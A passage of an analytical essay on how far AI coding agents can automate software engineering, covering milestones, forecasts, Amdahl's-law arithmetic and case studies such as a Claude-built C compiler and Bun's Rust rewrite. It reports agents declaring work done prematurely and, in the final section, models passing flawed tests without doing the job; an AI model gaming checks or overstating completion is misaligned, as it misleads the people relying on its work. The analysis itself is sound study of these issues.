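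Sometimes the client may not need an engineer. Kang and Shaw use the term "vernacular developers" for people who write software for their own purposes without much training in it, such as an accountant who builds her own forecasting tool. Vernacular developers vastly outnumber trained programmers. The accountant can use her knowledge of accounting to direct a good coding agent, which writes the code. Mechanize overlooks this possibility in its argument. If enough work moved this way, companies could stop needing software engineers without having anything like a drop-in remote worker, since they would still employ the accountants.

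Vernacular developers tend to judge a program by watching what it does, while professional engineers apply stricter checks. Watching is good enough for one person's forecasts, but it probably doesn't work for most large systems. A bank's ledger has to be right even in cases that nobody watches, and no single employee understands everything it does. The reduction argument is most convincing for software like this, where many people depend on the system, errors are expensive, and knowledge of what it should do is spread across the company.

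### What compilers did to the job

Compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run, now produce nearly all machine code. Erdil and colleagues note that this came nowhere near eliminating software engineers. Their second example is a web page that keeps loading more items as the reader scrolls. In 2000, a developer had to write a large amount of code by hand to build one. By 2025, a few lines were enough because somebody else had packaged the feature. The number of software engineers grew over those 25 years.

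Kang and Shaw expected AI to affect programming jobs much as compilers had. Compilers removed some jobs in writing machine instructions and added jobs in writing in higher-level languages, and AI would let programmers work at a higher level again. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who complained in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. On this view, programmers who instruct AI in English are using the next higher-level language.

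Patel used compilers to make a narrower point, that the share of lines written by AI is not very informative, since in some sense compilers write all of them. The history of compilers also shows that automating much of the work need not reduce employment.

The growth in jobs after compilers were introduced is weak evidence about what happens next, because agents are taking over some of the design decisions that compilers left to engineers. A programmer settles what the software will do before the compiler runs, and the compiler determines only how the machine will carry it out. An agent told to "accept bank transfers" has to decide how to record a payment that is still on its way, what the customer sees in the meantime, and when to give up waiting. The instruction doesn't specify any of this, and two runs of the same agent may decide it differently.

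Employment after compilers also depended on demand. The total hours engineers work equal the number of programs people want multiplied by the hours each one takes. If agents cut the hours per program from 100 to 10, people must want ten times as many programs to keep the same number of engineers busy. If the hours fall to zero, no amount of demand would keep engineers employed. In February 2026, Patel said he didn't yet see a renaissance of software, even though people reported starting many more projects with Claude Code. He also wondered how much broader benefit would follow even if he never had to correct the agent, because jobs involve more than self-contained programs.

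### The sceptics' position in 2026

Some engineers think the case is strongest once the code is running. Beckett (2026), a production engineer, argues in *A World Model for Operations* that his work of keeping large computer systems running lacks the easily obtained pass-or-fail signal that coding has. Whether a system in production is working correctly depends on several things at once and changes over time, and engineers often learn of a mistake only when something breaks. The staged release in the shop example gives a program some numbers to watch, but they come from real customers, and too slowly for millions of training attempts.

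Chris Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, divides engineering into execution, judgement about which problems are worth solving and how to formulate them, and taste, which he defines as determining what is good. He expects agents to take over execution completely, but thinks they need help with judgement and "truly struggle" with taste. One reason he gives is that reinforcement learning uses well-posed problems with clear objectives, which he considers a minority of the problems people need to solve.

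Paxton assumes that AI can solve any problem that someone can describe accurately and completely. This leaves a lot for people to do if Brooks was right that clients can't give such a description until they have tried some versions of the product. Two years before Paxton, Kang and Shaw thought high-level design was unlikely to be under threat, partly because it relies so much on tacit knowledge. But Paxton expects AI to produce more and more of the design documents too, and says that people can sometimes give it a high-level goal and accept the result as the finished product. He answers "Maybe, maybe" to the question of whether AI will one day be good at ill-posed problems.

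## What software engineers do, and which milestone counts as automation

Amodei and his critics disagree partly about what an engineer's job contains. O*NET OnLine, the official US database of occupations, was compiled for purposes that have little to do with forecasting. It lists 17 tasks for software developers, a group of about 1.7 million people in 2024. Only three of the tasks involve making or changing software: developing or directing testing, programming and documentation; modifying existing software to fix errors or improve it; and designing and developing systems with the help of mathematical models. The other 14 include analysing what users need, conferring with project managers, advising customers, writing reports, planning installations, monitoring running systems, supervising staff and training users.

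The list partly supports Amodei's view of the job. It has no entry for memos about a company's grand vision, which he excluded from the job, but it includes "reports or correspondence concerning project specifications, activities, or status" and a good deal of talking to customers and other departments. The count of tasks is weak evidence, though. O*NET doesn't report the hours spent on each task, so training users counts as much as programming. Two of the entries are about supervising people, and few developers do everything on the list.

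*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists tasks with AI in mind and focuses on work with code. The tasks are generating code; transforming it, for example by moving it to another programming language; testing and analysing it; maintaining it, which includes writing documentation and reviewing colleagues' changes; building the supporting code around a program; and proving mathematically that a program is correct. The list does not include finding out what customers want. Gu and colleagues hope that AI will take over most routine development while people concentrate on "the critical decisions of what to build" and on difficult trade-offs. An AI could therefore do every task on their list while people still did much of the work on O*NET's list.

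Gu and colleagues grade each task on three scales: how much code a change affects, how hard the reasoning is, and how autonomously the AI works. The autonomy scale includes dealing with the customer. At the low end, a person controls the work and gives the AI small pieces. At the high end, the AI works out which changes the software needs, follows the user's changing demands, and turns to a person only when it has to or for a final check. Adding bank transfers to the shop's website is a coding task at the low end and most of an engineer's job at the high end.

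Even a task that sounds like pure coding can include explaining things to people. When the developers of React, a widely used library for building web pages, rewrote its core algorithm, they had to keep existing programs working and teach outside developers new concepts without disrupting how those developers already thought about the library.

### How much of the time goes on coding

A 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft cites earlier estimates that put coding at 9% to 61% of a developer's working time. On these estimates, coding could be a small part of the job or most of it.

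Different definitions of "coding" could alone produce nearly the whole range. In an invented eight-hour day, an engineer spends 45 minutes writing new code, 100 minutes reading existing code to see where the change belongs, 90 minutes finding and fixing a bug, and 55 minutes writing and running tests. Reviewing a colleague's change takes 40 minutes, meetings take 90, messages 40, and a design document 20. Coding takes up 9% of the day if it means only writing new code, 60% if it also includes reading, fixing and testing, and 69% if it includes the review as well.

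How engineers spend their time also varies a lot with seniority and the stage of a project, and surveys that ask them to recall it can give different results from direct observation. So no single percentage describes the profession, and anyone who quotes one should say what it measures.

Coding agents make the narrow definition almost useless. Under it, Cherny, who no longer edits code by hand, would count as doing almost no coding. But he told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think "we're at the point where you can be totally hands-off", especially with programs that many people run, because someone has to make sure the code is correct and safe. Under the broad definition, his coding time has probably fallen much less than the time he spends typing code.

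### What free coding would be worth

Brooks's formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, turns these shares into speed-ups. A more general version also covers coding that gets faster without becoming free. If coding takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. When coding is free, *s*/*k* disappears, which leaves Brooks's version.

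If AI reduced coding time to zero, an engineer would work 1.10 times as fast with *s* at 9%, and 2.56 times as fast with *s* at 61%. At 61%, a tenfold improvement in coding already makes her 2.2 times as fast, so further improvement adds very little. Progress on the remaining work adds a lot more. If coding took no time and AI also halved the time she spends on the other 39%, her speed would double to 5.1 times the original.

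The formula is a rough guide because it treats the rest of the job as fixed. Automating the coding also creates new work. If checking the agents' output adds 20 hours for every 100 the engineer used to work, the speed-up at 61% falls from 2.56 to 1.7. Quick coding can also remove work, as when two colleagues build both versions of a feature instead of arguing about which is better.

An agent can also work on a change all night and take none of the engineer's time, if she is asleep or busy with the next design. The relevant measure is how much of her attention the coding takes. The formula also covers only how fast a fixed amount of work gets done, not whether anyone wants the extra software or whether the company's other departments can keep up.

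### Milestones on the way to automation

Amodei told Patel that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts. When he said AI would write 90% of code, they thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He called those two claims "worlds apart" and listed five successive milestones: AI writes 90% of the code, AI writes all of it, AI does 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks, AI does all of today's tasks, and demand for engineers falls by 90%.

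Whether AI has reached the third step depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Suppose 90 of an engineer's 100 tasks take an hour each and the other ten take nine hours each. AI that does the 90 short ones does 90% of the tasks but saves only half of the hours, which makes her twice as fast. If the ten long tasks are the ones that require difficult design work, AI could reach the third step by task count with little design skill.

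The fourth step covers only today's tasks. Amodei doesn't think that engineers lose their jobs when AI can do everything they do now, because they can move to higher-level work, such as managing the AI. The fifth step, a 90% fall in demand for engineers, would remove most or all of that option. If companies want the same amount of software as before, it would also require AI to remove 90% of engineers' hours. Coding accounts for 61% of those hours on the highest estimate, so automating coding alone would not be enough.

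The AI Futures Project used a different milestone in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers building experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to prioritize. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to choose research about as well as a median researcher at a leading AI company, but their definition doesn't require it.

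They also imagined an AI that could reliably do month-long projects in large codebases when it had clear instructions and unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. They then estimated how much longer it would take before the AI could do the same with no tests and only a vague description of what to deliver. Lifland's median was six months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's was three, and the combined estimate from the forecasting company FutureSearch was just over 18 months.

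All three forecasters treated missing feedback as a delay that ordinary progress would overcome, which is closer to Amodei's view than to Patel's. They had little evidence beyond RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scores, and how much worse models did when they could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. These results give some indication of how much a score helps a model while it works, but little of whether the model can work out what a vague request means. The forecasters' ranges reflect this uncertainty, with FutureSearch's running from under two months to almost five years.

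The AI Futures Project has since moved to a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its earlier *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead requires that a project with no human coders go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, with the AI using up to 5% of the project's computing power.

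The same organisation defines a fairly precise version of the drop-in remote worker, which it calls "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI. Such a system is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not necessarily all at the same time. The three months of preparation make TED-AI slightly easier to reach than a true drop-in worker, which has to fit into the job as it already exists.

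| Milestone | What has to be true | Ungraded work the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of code | AI writes nine lines in ten | None: people can plan and check every change |
| 100% of code | AI writes every line | None, as long as people can describe each change they want |
| 90% of end-to-end tasks | AI does nine in ten of engineers' tasks, including set-up, testing and memos | Some, but the hardest designs may fall in the last tenth |
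| 100% of today's tasks | AI does everything engineers do now | All the design documents, requirements and reviews that engineers now handle |
| 90% less demand for engineers | Companies want a tenth as many engineers | The above, plus most of the new work engineers would move to |
| Superhuman coder | AI does any coding task in AI research, far faster than the best engineer | Design within a coding task, but not ideas or priorities |
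| Automated Coder, layoff test | An AI company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | Only what the remaining staff cannot take over |
| Automated Coder, matching test | AI without coders keeps up with coders without AI | The same, as long as the project goes as fast |
| Drop-in remote worker | AI takes over a remote job as a new hire would | All of that job, including learning how the company works |

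### Passing the layoff test with people still writing the designs

The Automated Coder milestone requires less than Amodei's fourth step, although it sounds as if it would make software engineers unnecessary. Suppose an AI company has 100 engineers and 50 researchers. Without AI, the engineers would finish 100 projects a year. The company keeps its AI and dismisses the engineers, so the researchers write the design documents, hand them to coding agents and review the results. If they finish 120 projects a year this way, the company is better off without the engineers than without the AI, and it passes the layoff test.

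Yet people still write every design at this company, so its agents may be very good at writing code that passes tests and poor at deciding what the code should do. Such agents would pass the matching test too, because they complete 120 projects and human coders would have finished 100. They would fail Amodei's fourth step, since today's engineers write design documents and these agents don't, and they would fail as drop-in workers on their first vague assignment. Verifiable skill could therefore be enough for the Automated Coder but fall well short of the whole job.

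The example leaves out that researchers who write designs have less time for research. It also requires people who can write a good design. AI companies have plenty of them, because many of their researchers program. If a bank dismissed its engineers, the remaining staff would know much more about lending than about how to specify a ledger. The layoff test is therefore easiest to pass at AI companies, for which the AI Futures Project defined it, and news that one of them had reached the Automated Coder milestone would be weaker evidence that a bank could do without its engineers.

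Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, summarised a different scale, by Dan Shapiro, that runs from "spicy autocomplete" to the "dark software factory". This arrangement is one step below the top, where a person acts more like an engineering manager and works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest. A company at that step could pass the layoff test.

### Has a company already reached it?

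No company has had to choose between its engineers and its coding AI, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic would arguably already choose the AI. Claude writes most of the company's code, and without it, people who have not typed code for months would have to start again. Anthropic would also fall behind rivals that kept their coding agents. Many of Anthropic's researchers could direct agents themselves, so losing everyone with the title of engineer might hurt less than it seems.

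But this case mostly shows how much a company would lose without AI, and the comparison also depends on how much it would lose without its engineers. Suppose AI has doubled the engineers' output. Giving up AI would then halve it. Dismissing the engineers would reduce output by less only if the agents and the remaining staff could produce more than half of the current output on their own. The doubling doesn't show that they could, because it depended on engineers steering the agents all day.

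The available evidence from Anthropic suggests that they couldn't yet. According to METR's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up research and development there mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully on its own. METR did see some signs that independent work would soon matter more. Anthropic has also kept adding technical staff, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that valued its AI more than all its engineers could still want more engineers to work with it.

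The AI Futures Project itself still treats the Automated Coder milestone as a future event. Its August 2026 update gives Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. That gap is large even allowing for large errors in both numbers, so the milestone had probably still not been reached in autumn 2026.

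### Where current measurements fall on the ladder

Nearly all the measurements come from companies that sell coding AI, and each counts something different. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is a share of merged code, so it belongs on or just below Amodei's first step. By his own account, Cherny has reached the second step, but he is one person. According to Fortune, he predicted in February that many other companies and programmers would reach it by the end of 2026. We can't tell from Anthropic's figure or Cherny's account who decided what the code should do.

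Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to that. It measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Anthropic put at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index is more demanding than the ladder's third step in that it covers research as well as engineering, but less demanding in that Claude can lead work while a person supervises it. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. If models overrate other models' work, the index is too high, though it would still have risen since February unless the overrating had grown too.

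The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. But the curve started close to zero six months earlier, so many extrapolations fit it, and the last part of the work may well be the hardest to automate.

OpenAI's 35% success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours is far too low for the company to claim it can automate 90% of end-to-end tasks of that length. Together, the measurements put the leading companies at or near the top of the two steps that concern lines of code, but clearly below the steps that concern whole tasks.

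### When forecasters expect the milestones

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project explains that time horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from about three years to one, after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That a single model led him to cut the estimate by two-thirds shows how uncertain the link is between a time horizon and the ability to replace engineers.

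In its August update, AI Futures Project tried to avoid this problem by extrapolating the speed-up from AI directly. It calls the speed-up factor *uplift* and assumes that uplift − 1, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift is now 2 and has to reach 20, so the added part has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which leads to the spring of 2028.

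The finishing line matters much less here. Moving it from 20 times to 32, as in the project's full model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters more, since starting from 1.2 instead of 2 pushes the date back by about a year. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported an average of four times in April.

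Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt the straight extrapolation. An uplift of 20 means that AI has taken over tasks that used to fill at least 95% of the working time. If AI could never speed up a fifth of the work, uplift would level off below five, however quickly it had doubled before. AI Futures Project's full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, because the forecasters think it unrealistic that some important ones would always stay with people. They are probably right that this wouldn't last forever, but the forecast would still be wrong if AI couldn't speed up that fifth for five years.

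Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, raises a version of this worry. He thinks the bottleneck could be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI model reasons honestly about its own work and does what people intend. If technical skill is of little use without these and they improve more slowly, growth in uplift could slow. Partly for such reasons, he puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the forecasting model's 70%.

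A third way to estimate the date is to compare events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The project judged in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. All these dates depend on AI companies moving as fast as the technology allows.

METR's report on Anthropic in November then shortened the forecasts sharply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that all the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's own median had been around 2030. This milestone is an AI that can do all of AI research, including choosing what to investigate, as well as the best human researchers. Under the project's December 2025 definitions, it must also qualify as an Automated Coder. Unless the forecasters have changed that condition, they expect an Automated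 Coder by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, the near-equivalent of a drop-in remote worker, would arrive before 2028. So they see a good chance that the easiest and the hardest of these milestones fall within a year or so of each other. In their forecasting model, automated coding lets an AI company run its experiments faster, the faster research yields AIs with better research taste, and those AIs automate the rest of the job. Coding skill alone isn't enough for the whole job, and the model treats research taste as a separate ability with its own rate of improvement. If taste improves slowly, AI Futures Project's reasoning implies a longer wait between an AI that can replace the coders and one that can decide what to work on.

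## Which parts of the work can be checked automatically

A test suite checks some parts of an engineer's job very well and others hardly at all. The table lists ten parts, with rough estimates of how long a mistake in each stays hidden.

| Part of the work | What a program can grade | What it misses | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Whether the reported case now works and the old tests still pass | Whether the fix removes the cause | Minutes if a test covers it, otherwise when a user hits a similar case |
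| New feature | Whether it does what its tests describe | Cases nobody thought of, and whether anyone wants the feature | Days or weeks after release |
| Performance | Speed and memory use on fixed inputs | Real use that differs from those inputs | Minutes on the fixed inputs, weeks in real use |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | Whether behaviour stays the same | Whether the new structure is easier to work with | Months, when someone next changes that code |
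| Security | Known kinds of flaw, and whether a known attack still works | Attacks nobody has tried | Possibly years, when an attacker finds the flaw |
| Interface design | Whether the buttons work and the page fits the screen | Whether people understand it | Days, once people use it |
| Comments | Whether they exist and name the right inputs | Whether they are true and tell the next reader what she needs | Months or years, when someone relies on a wrong one |
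| Design document | Whether it has the required headings | Whether the design is good | Months or years, when the team extends the system |
| Requirements | Whether they contradict each other, if someone writes them in a formal language | Whether they match what the customer needs | When the customer sees the product |
| Incident response (getting a failed system running again) | Whether error rates are back to normal | Whether the cause is gone | Minutes for the symptom, the next outage for the cause |

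Every task in the table has some parts that can be checked automatically and some that can't, so the job doesn't divide cleanly into verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Even bug fixes have qualities that tests don't check, as with the pasted function that passed the leap-day tests.

How soon a mistake is found depends partly on the tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the checks on Bun, Sumner's widely used program for running JavaScript. Some checks work while the code runs on an engineer's machine, others when she uploads a change, and others only after the change has joined the main code. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory that the program had already released, and some caused crashes. Bun was first written in Zig, which leaves it to engineers to avoid this mistake. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects a program that makes it, so the engineer finds out within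 minutes. But this works only for mistakes that somebody can define exactly, and nobody has such a definition of a confusing design.

### The work that Mechanize found hard to grade

Erdil and colleagues named three things that are much harder to grade than whether a change passes its tests. The first is whether an agent follows open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full specification in mind. The second is whether its code is maintainable, meaning people can keep changing it with reasonable effort. The third is whether it avoids "trapdoor decisions", early choices that are easy to make but hard to undo.

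In *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, Timbs gives the example of a product manager's open-ended instruction that users should be able to save their work. Somebody then has to decide what happens when the user is offline, how long the program keeps trying, and which version to keep when two people edit the same document. A program can test any of these answers once somebody has chosen it. Timbs concludes that reinforcement learning won't solve software, but his example doesn't fully support this, since a model may already know the usual answers from pretraining.

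Maintainability has some automatic measures, such as how much code is duplicated or how long the functions are. These measures are weak because a model can lower the numbers without making the code easier to change.

Tests can miss a trapdoor decision, whose problems appear only once it is hard to reverse. Suppose a shop owner's software stores each price as a number without a currency. Every test passes until she starts selling abroad three years later. By then the shop has thousands of old orders in this format, and her accountant's software reads the same numbers. Training could penalise this choice only by simulating those three years or by using a judge who foresees the problem.

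### Why a cheap check helps twice

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post describes three kinds of task, which differ in when easy-to-run checks help. On tasks that the model can check for itself, they help both in training and during the job. On tasks like the leap-day bug, where hidden tests define the right answer, they help only in training. They hardly help at all on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as writing a good design document. During a long job, several copies of the model can also write tests independently, so that one copy's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole project.

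Checking for mistakes during a long job can make success much more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a project takes 200 steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the result. It would succeed in 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its attempts. If tests let it catch and repair 95% of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake would fall to 0.05% per step, and it would succeed in 0.9995²⁰⁰, or 90%, of its attempts.

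The same numbers give a time horizon, measured in steps. If the model makes mistakes at a rate *e* and catches a share *c* of them, it completes half of all projects that are about

0.69 / (*e*(1 − *c*))

steps long. Without any checks that is 69 steps. Catching 75% of mistakes makes the horizon 4 times longer, catching 95% makes it 20 times longer, and catching 99% makes it 100 times longer. The first two figures match the gap that Greenblatt had expected for ESNI tasks and the one he later estimated, and he thinks that well over 100 times is plausible. Nobody has measured *c*, so the match means little. But the formula shows how a fairly small error about how well models catch their mistakes could produce a fivefold error about the horizon.

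It also makes sense of his claim that horizons on these tasks are growing faster than exponentially. The horizon doubles each time the model halves the share of mistakes it misses, and a model that caught every mistake could work on a project of any length.

If one mistake in ten never shows up in a test, *c* can't rise above 90%, and the horizon can't become more than ten times longer however much the model tests. The limit would be lower for a project with many decisions like the missing currency.

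### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt gave his agents one to two hours' worth of written guidance, much of it reusable, and then let them work mostly alone. In one of his two big software projects, the agents' program came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. In the other, their program was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind.

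They also set poor priorities and tended to declare the job done before trying anything difficult. He had to remind them to keep going and to clean up their code, although he had already asked for this in his instructions. He has since found methods that he thinks would have made the code quality mostly acceptable, though not great.

The same set-up did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. Greenblatt judged that the agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, against 3 to 12 months on the software projects. Although this task was also easy and cheap to check, the agents struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments. This is only one task, but it suggests that a good check helps far less when the work needs new ideas. Greenblatt expects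 similar trouble with software that is hard to build in small steps, such as programs that run on many machines at once.

Ordinary work at AI companies is harder for models than the tasks in METR's suite. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks is half or a third of the horizon on METR's tasks. With his factor of 20, the horizon on ESNI tasks is 40 to 60 times longer than on these internal tasks.

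### Long tasks that divide into short ones

Checking may also explain less of the 20-fold gap than Greenblatt first suggested, because the same tasks are unusually easy to divide. One example is copying an existing program that comes with a large set of tests. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write that piece, make sure the other tests still pass, and leave. A long series of people who each stay for a few days could finish the program without any of them understanding all of it.

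On this view, the relevant number is the shortest stint that would still let the relay finish the project. For the projects that impressed Greenblatt, that might be a few days or a week, even if one person would need a year to do the whole thing. Greenblatt broadly accepts this, but adds that an AI with a one-week horizon in this sense could still have a large effect because a company can run so many copies.

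The distinction matters a good deal for automating an engineer's job. The relay would make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. People report much the same problems with large AI-written projects. The relay would also do badly on work that nobody can divide into smaller tasks.

### Writing a C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into this problem in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

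At first, existing compiler test suites served as the check, and each copy worked on a different failing test. Then the copies tried to compile the Linux operating system, which is one enormous task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 copies were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random few with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, Claude's compiler had to have mishandled one of those few files, so each copy could look for a different bug.

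Most of Carlini's effort went into tests and feedback of this kind. He writes that the check has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". So the agents wrote the code, and an expert worked out how to check it and divide the work.

The finished compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of the tests in most suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off. Speed is easy to measure, and Carlini had put one copy of the model in charge of it, so a missing check doesn't explain the inefficiency. New features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard but could not get the model past several of these problems. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who has built some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner took the project to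 show that AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun had a much better check from the start. Its engineers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the tests, which contain over a million comparisons, would run unchanged whether Bun was in Zig or Rust. Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, with up to 64 copies working at once. At least two other copies looked for reasons each change was wrong, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that made it. After 11 days every test passed on all six kinds of computer, and Sumner checked that Claude hadn't skipped any.

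The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. But Willison (2026) found some outside evidence for this, an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

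This appears to be the rewrite that Cherny credited in August to Opus 5 and a single instruction. But in his first-hand account, Sumner says he used an early version of a different model, Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with it how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, tried the method on three files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days, changing their instructions when something went wrong.

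The new version passed every test, but it also had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a temporary value Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Another came from a line that Rust leaves out of the released version of a program, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but broke for users. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all.

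The project did reverse a trapdoor decision. Sumner chose Zig in 2021, and he writes that until very recently a program like Bun could not change its language afterwards. Good tests made it possible to do so in 11 days for $165,000. This worked because the new Bun was meant to behave exactly like the old one and even keep its structure. The shop's missing currency would be harder to fix this way, because there the old program's behaviour has to change.

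### Building programs from a standard or a working copy

The compiler and Bun are single projects that their authors chose to write about, whereas benchmarks also include failures. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 22 published standards, such as those for file formats and programming languages, and had them write a program that follows each one. The agents worked in MoonBit, a language so new that there was little code to copy. They saw a tenth of the tests and could resubmit their work until it also passed the hidden ones.

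GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, solved 19 of the 22 tasks, including 5 of the 8 hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Some failures were close. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for solving logic puzzles counted as a failure even though it passed 4,295 of 4,312 tests. Newer models would probably do better. On hard tasks, the strongest models used 41% to 65% of their actions to read code, much more than they used to write it.

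The benchmark fixes in advance which functions each program offers its users, so the agents design only the internals. Zhang and colleagues don't score speed or memory use, and hidden tests can't show whether anyone could maintain the code.

*MirrorCode* checks an agent's code by comparing its output with that of an existing program. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark with METR. The agent can run the original program as often as it likes and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code. It has to write a new program that gives exactly the same output. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests, since an agent that saw them all could store the answers. It also scores the agent's code in a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't secretly call it.

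*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4.7 copied gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, this attempt failed, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

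The models had probably seen some of the original programs in pretraining, which may have helped. But Epoch AI found that they failed on some programs they seemed to have memorised and succeeded on others they didn't seem to have memorised, so memory is unlikely to be the main reason they succeeded.

In all of these projects, someone else had already specified what the program should do, through a standard, an old program or a set of tests. The projects are strong evidence that models can do months of engineering when they are given such a specification. They provide very little evidence about the rows for requirements and design documents.

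### Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026

In the spring, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult ESNI tasks. He expected the horizon at 90% reliability to be more like hours or days.

Little more than a month is left, and the Bun project, at about three person-years, fits the lower end of this range. But Sumner steered it, and one success doesn't give a success rate. MirrorCode does give one. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer months. That suggests a horizon of weeks or months for the models then available. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so "years" may be true by now, but there is no comparable evidence for "decades".

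### Passing the test without doing the job

A model that learns from a test, or keeps trying until it passes one, will settle on any solution that passes. Doing the job is usually the easiest way to pass, but sometimes there is an easier way.

When a task is harder, a larger share of the solutions that pass its tests are wrong, even if the tests stay the same. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct solution and 5% of incorrect ones. On an easy task, 900 of a model's 1,000 attempts are correct. Of the 100 incorrect attempts, 5 pass, so fewer than 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong. On a hard task, only 100 attempts are correct, and 45 of the 900 incorrect ones pass. Now 31% of the accepted solutions are wrong, and training rewards those 45 as much as the 100 correct ones.

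*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how such tests go wrong. The team turns changes from GitHub into training tasks, and keeps a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Some tasks met this condition but were still unfair, because the instructions referred to private discussions that the model couldn't read, or the tests checked something other than what the instructions asked for. Some tests even required a spelling mistake that the original programmer had made. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to have such faults. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability, although lucky passes can also inflate the score.

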